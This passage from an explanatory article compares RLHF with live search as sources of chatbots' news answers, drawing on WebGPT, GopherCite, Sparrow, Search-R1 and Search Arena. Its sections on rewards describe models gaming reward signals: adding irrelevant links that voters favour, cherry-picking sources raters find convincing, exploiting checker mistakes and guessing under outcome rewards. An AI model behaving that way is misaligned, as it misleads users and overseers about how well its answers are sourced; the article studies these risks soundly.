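A user's reply in words is a harder case because it can contain a fact. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on users' next messages. A judge model reads each user's reply and scores the previous answer +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint.

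Suppose the model answers "Rivera won" and the user writes "No, Holm won." The software adds a hint about Holm to the context and records the probabilities the model now gives each token. It then adjusts the weights so that the model comes closer to those probabilities without the hint. This moves information from the context into the weights, which ordinary chatbots don't do during a conversation.

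In principle, a model could learn a piece of news this way, but in the main experiments, this part of the training adjusted only the four tokens the model already considered most likely at each position. These would include "Holm", with a probability of 0.3, but not "Okafor", at one in a million, so the hint wouldn't push the model directly towards "Okafor". Reinforcement learning in general faces the same obstacle in a different form.

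Wang and colleagues tested simple preferences rather than facts, using three simulated users: a student who disliked bold text and numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. With one model shared by all three, answers matched the preferences after 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 and 14.9 for two memory systems. With a separate model trained for each user, the advantage disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both memory systems). Wang and colleagues still see a benefit in training because, unlike memory systems, it doesn't add text to every later context.

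The simulated users were language models, so these experiments contained no human feedback. With real users, a judge would base the reward on people's reactions, but the developer hasn't trained that judge on human comparisons. "Reinforcement learning from user replies" would be a more precise name.

Most chatbots don't learn continuously from live use, according to researchers who build ones that do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on ordinary conversations and says that current conversational models rely on feedback that experts supplied in advance. Wang and colleagues describe standard RLHF as collecting data and training in separate phases. Cursor's researchers write that most other providers use fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months. All three groups have a reason to stress how new their own methods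 are, but their descriptions agree.

### What the mistake can cost

Calling live search RLHF can make a news answer look better checked than it is. "Human feedback" suggests that a person has approved the answer, but the raters finished their work before the event took place. Perhaps nobody has compared the chatbot's sentence about Holm with the report it cites. The opposite confusion is also risky, because a user who believes the model learns continuously has no reason to check whether search was on. Mishra makes a related argument that the database theory may lead people to trust generated text as if it were a verified record. The survey didn't measure trust, so this is a reasonable suspicion and not a finding. It did find that only about half of adults knew AI systems can make things up.

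Relatively few people say they depend on chatbots for news. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 7% of American adults relied on AI tools for news and information a great deal or a fair amount, and 57% didn't use them for news at all. But many more see answers based on retrieval. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) puts the share of adults who ever read the summaries above search results at 60%.

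A wrong explanation can also lead to the wrong repair. After ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Marcus reported in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the problem was gone a couple of hours later and that OpenAI had apparently patched it. He wrote that AI companies use large numbers of people to correct such errors one by one, but he didn't mention RLHF or offer evidence of a human correction in this case. A successful search would have produced the same change, and CJR blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. OpenAI needs faster correctors if Marcus is right, but if CJR is right, it needs to fix the part of the product that decides whether to search.

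For the election question, a developer who mistakes a failed search for an RLHF failure might pay raters for thousands of new comparisons. These could make the model more willing to admit ignorance, but they wouldn't add the missing report to the search index. If a developer instead mistakes flattery for a lack of current information, they might buy a news feed and still have a chatbot that flatters its users.

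Confusing training with retrieval can also lead users to choose the wrong privacy setting. Someone who wants to keep a post out of Grok's answers might switch off X's setting for training and fine-tuning. On its help page, X doesn't say that this stops Grok from finding the post in a search. It tells people to make their accounts private to prevent both training and search use.

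## Systems in which human feedback trains the use of search

Human judgements can train a chatbot to use live search well. This training changes how the model words its queries, which passages it picks and how it cites them, but current information still comes from the pages it finds. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known early example about a year before ChatGPT and described it in *WebGPT* (2021).

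### A browser made of text

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that operates a simple web browser by writing commands. At each step, the software gives the model a text with the question, the quotes collected so far, its past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model replies with one command:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's search engine Bing and shows the results |
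| Click | Opens a link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where certain words occur |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around a page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote | Saves a passage with the title and site of its page |
| End | Stops browsing, to write an answer or to reject the question as nonsense or controversial |

One example question is how to train the neighbourhood's crows to bring gifts. The session starts with a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts". The next steps are opening a page called "Gifts From Crows", quoting a passage and going back to the results.

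WebGPT's context is reset at every step, so this text is its only record of its browsing. Browsing ends after at most 100 actions, or when the quotes reach a maximum length. The software then gives the model only the question and the quotes, and the model writes an answer with numbered references.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and 64 attempts

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so it needed examples. Contractors used a graphical version of the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model learned to imitate the contractors' use of the browser through supervised fine-tuning.

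Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each with its references. They were told to check whether each claim was common knowledge or had support from a reliable reference, without having to find out for themselves whether it was true, and then to judge which answer was more useful overall. Most of the detailed checks were optional nine times out of ten, and only the overall judgement was used in training. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,000 hours across both tasks.

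Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used its scores for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, and for best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 attempts at each question.

Their best model had 175 billion weights and answered each question with the best of its 64 attempts. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references from the model's answers and hired new contractors, who got much shorter instructions.

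Under those instructions, the contractors were to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all counted as correct answers to a question about the current US president. WebGPT had live access to the web, but the 69% figure doesn't measure whether its answers were up to date.

Reinforcement learning contributed nothing to either result. People preferred the version trained with reinforcement learning to the model that had only imitated the demonstrations 58% of the time, and they preferred the best of 64 attempts to that same model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods brought hardly any extra benefit, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their best model. In that model, human comparisons only determined which of 64 finished answers people saw. The best version of WebGPT was therefore not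 an RLHF model by the strict definition, although the project also trained one that was.

*WebGPT* suggests several reasons why selection worked better. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the results afterwards. Reinforcement learning also makes the attempts more alike and may exploit the reward model's mistakes more easily. But selection multiplies the computing needed for every question, while reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing once, during training, and adds none when the model answers.

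### GopherCite and Sparrow

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, one of two similar systems DeepMind built in 2022. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged, so training affects only how it reads and quotes the results. It supports each answer with a passage from one of the pages, and the software can force the model to copy the passage word for word.

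Raters judged whether each GopherCite answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote given with it was enough to support it. The best versions met both criteria on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of ELI5 questions. Each set had only about 120 questions, so the margin of error is six or seven percentage points.

Menick and colleagues also let GopherCite answer "I don't know" whenever the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it declined 30% of the questions, over 90% of its remaining short answers and over 80% of its ELI5 answers passed.

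*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which can also decide whether to search. Raters chose between four replies to the same message, two written with Google results and two without. If a rater chose a reply based on a search, that choice trained the reward model to favour searching in response to that kind of message, and to favour the query used. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's queries were scored separately from its replies.

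When Sparrow gave evidence, raters judged its answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Its choice of whether to give evidence matched the raters' judgment of whether the message called for it in about 90% of cases. With this kind of training, raters' comparisons of answers about last year's election can make a model more likely to search for the result of this year's, even though the raters can't know that result when they make the comparisons.

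The next table separates the effects of reinforcement learning and selection. For WebGPT, it gives the share of comparisons won against the model trained only on demonstrations. For the other two systems, it gives the share of plausible and supported answers.

| System | Supervised fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning and selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 50% (by definition) | 58% | 68% (best of 64) | Little further gain |
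| GopherCite, short questions | 50% | 61% | 80% (best of 64) | 75% (best of 64) |
| GopherCite, ELI5 | 36% | 46% | 58% (best of 64) | 67% (best of 16) |
| Sparrow | 57% | 68% (best of 2) | 76% (best of 8) | 78% (best of 8) |

Reinforcement learning helps most when the system makes only one attempt. When the system selects from several attempts, the effect of adding reinforcement learning ranges from a gain of nine points on ELI5 to a loss of five on short questions, and most of these differences are close to the margin of error. In all three systems, selection improved results more than reinforcement learning did.

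### One training episode, step by step

Many recent systems use reinforcement learning, but no human comparisons, to learn to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way.

Suppose a developer uses the training question "In which town was the winner of yesterday's election born?" and knows that the answer is Marlow, Holm's birthplace. One episode would then run as follows:

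1. The software gives the model the question, with instructions to reason first, to search if it lacks information, and to mark its final answer.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a query, such as "election result", between two markers.
3. At the closing marker, the software stops the model, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the context.
4. The model continues from there. It now has a report of Holm's victory in its context and writes a second query, about Holm's birthplace. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was wrong and that it should think again.
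5. The episode ends when the model gives an answer or has used up its permitted number of actions.
6. A program compares the answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
7. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the reasoning, queries and answers of successful episodes more probable.

One version of the method runs several episodes for each question and compares their rewards. If two of five episodes end with the correct answer, "Marlow", and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.4. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the successful episodes an advantage of +0.6 and the others −0.4, before any rescaling.

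Step 7 skips the retrieved passages and changes only the probabilities of text the model wrote itself, although the passages still influence what the model writes next. If they were included, training would also push the model towards or away from producing their words. Jin and colleagues tested both versions on seven sets of questions, and average accuracy was 43.1% when the passages were skipped and 34.3% when they were included.

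They also compared the full method with its parts, using models with 7 billion weights:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training and no search | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Retrieval without training | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.1% |

Retrieval and training each helped, but combining them worked far better than either alone. For the models with 3 billion weights, the gain over retrieval alone was smaller, from 27.0% to 32.5% for the best trained version. The larger model learned to search more often as training went on.

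This method uses reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so it isn't RLHF in the strict sense. In the experiments, the model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the results measured its skill at searching, not its knowledge of the news.

Training on live search is slow and expensive because each episode may need several queries. *ZeroSearch* (2025) mentions systems trained with commercial search engines such as Google, but avoids that cost by using a language model to simulate the search engine. A model trained this way can learn when to search and what to search for, though the search results it trains on contain no current news. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trains the model in two stages. The model first learns to call the search tool, then learns to use it to answer questions correctly.

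A search tool's description doesn't always match what it searches. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the description mentions web search, but the tool searches only a fixed collection of documents.

### Rewarding the right step

A reward for the final answer credits every step of a successful episode equally. If a model makes one useful search and three pointless ones before answering correctly, training reinforces all four. *PiCA* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias in training. Its method rewards each step according to how likely the model is to succeed, given everything it has done so far.

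A more serious problem for news is that such a reward, as *SOAR* (2026) notes, can't distinguish an answer based on a retrieved page from one based on the model's internal knowledge. A model that names Holm with a probability of 0.27 and never reads a report would still receive the full reward in about a quarter of its attempts, so some of its training would encourage guessing.

*STAMP* (2026) addresses both problems by giving extra credit to the search or reading step that first brought up each cited document that supports the answer. A checking model determines which documents do. On the election question, only the first query to find the election-night report would earn credit for it.

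### What people reward in answers that use search

The most detailed public evidence on people's preferences comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. From March to May 2025, they ran a website where users asked questions, read two anonymous answers from models with web search and voted for the better one. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or a summary of several sources.

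Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula to find out what the votes depended on. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that an answer one unit higher on their normalised citation scale has a predicted 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, but its effect was less than half as strong for simple factual questions.

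The researchers then used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285. Irrelevant citations, to pages that neither supported nor contradicted the claim, had almost the same coefficient, 0.273.

Voters also tended to favour answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia. This may be partly because Wikipedia is often too broad or too old for the question. In one example about sports news, an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which had more recent information, beat one that cited Wikipedia.

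These are correlations, so an answer with many citations may have won for some other reason, such as covering the topic more fully. The votes are also subjective. When three experts looked at a sample of 100, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance.

### Learning to look well sourced

A reward model trained on votes like these could score an answer higher for adding a link, whether or not the link supports anything. Reinforcement learning would then amplify the preference, as it can with flattery. A reward difference of 0.273 corresponds to a 57–43 split between voters. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both kinds of answer equally often, the best policy would add the irrelevant link 94% of the time. No published experiment has tested this by training a model on the Search Arena votes, so the 94% figure is only an illustration of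 the risk.

Better instructions for raters reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. WebGPT's raters had to consider whether references supported the claims, but they saw only the references the model had chosen. *WebGPT* warns that this gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if most of the evidence points the other way. The paper reports early signs of this, since the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question.

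GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation because it was given the chosen quote without the rest of the page. A quote can also support a false answer. Raters judged 59% of GopherCite's replies to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to be plausible and supported, but only 22% of the replies were both true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues explain that few pages deny that the drink gives people wings, so the model has little to quote in support of a truthful answer.

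Researchers have tried several ways to make rewards depend on the sources themselves:

- **Checking the chain of evidence.** *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a question down into a list of requirements and has a language model check how many of them the answer meets with cited support. The policy earns this extra reward only if its final answer is also correct, so a long list of good citations can't make up for a wrong answer. The paper reports fewer shortcuts and better factual accuracy.
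- **Allowing only real sources.** *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion weights to find the missing citation in a passage from a scientific paper. The model must choose a paper that it has actually retrieved from the database Semantic Scholar, so it can't invent one. It earns a reward only if it finds the paper that the passage's author cited.
- **Tracing the search.** *STAMP* gives credit to the steps that found supporting documents, so an irrelevant citation brings no credit to the search behind it.

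None of these methods relies on whether an answer looks well sourced to a voter, but they have other weaknesses. *Chaining the Evidence* and *STAMP* need a checking model, which can make mistakes that a policy may learn to exploit. *ATTRICITE* treats the author's citation as the only right one, although another paper might support the passage equally well. All three also need a correct answer or citation for comparison, which is hard to supply for a request such as "What does Holm's victory mean for the economy?"

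*WebGPT* and Menick and colleagues both propose debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. One model would look for evidence for a claim, another would look for evidence against it, and a person would judge between them. Neither tested this.

### The election answer, part by part

Suppose a chatbot answers the election question with "Holm won with 52.4% of the vote, according to a provisional count", and links to the election-night report. Its parts have different origins:

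| Part of the answer | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The decision to search | Training, unless a separate router made the decision |
| The search terms | Training, with today's date from the context |
| "Holm" and "52.4%" | The retrieved page |
| "Provisional" | The page supplied the fact, and training made the model more likely to mention it |
| The link | The search supplied the address, and training taught the model to cite it |
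| A short, direct sentence | Training |

Human comparisons may have shaped any of the trained parts, as they did in Sparrow, but so may supervised fine-tuning or checkable rewards.

*CO-GRAFT* (2026) measures how much different parts of a search model's work contribute to its improvement from reinforcement learning. It combines the versions of the model from before and after training, using one or the other for each of four tasks: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the query, and writing the final answer. This gives 16 combinations. For one trained model, the decision whether to search or answer accounted for 50% of the improvement on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Writing the final answer accounted for 17% of one model's improvement on Natural Questions.

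The correct answer to one question in the study was "United Nations Emergency Force". Before reinforcement learning, the model searched once and answered "Sir William Randal Cremer", the name of a Nobel Peace Prize winner. After training, using the same search tool, it searched four times, found passages on the Canadian politician Lester B. Pearson and his part in the Suez Crisis, and answered correctly.
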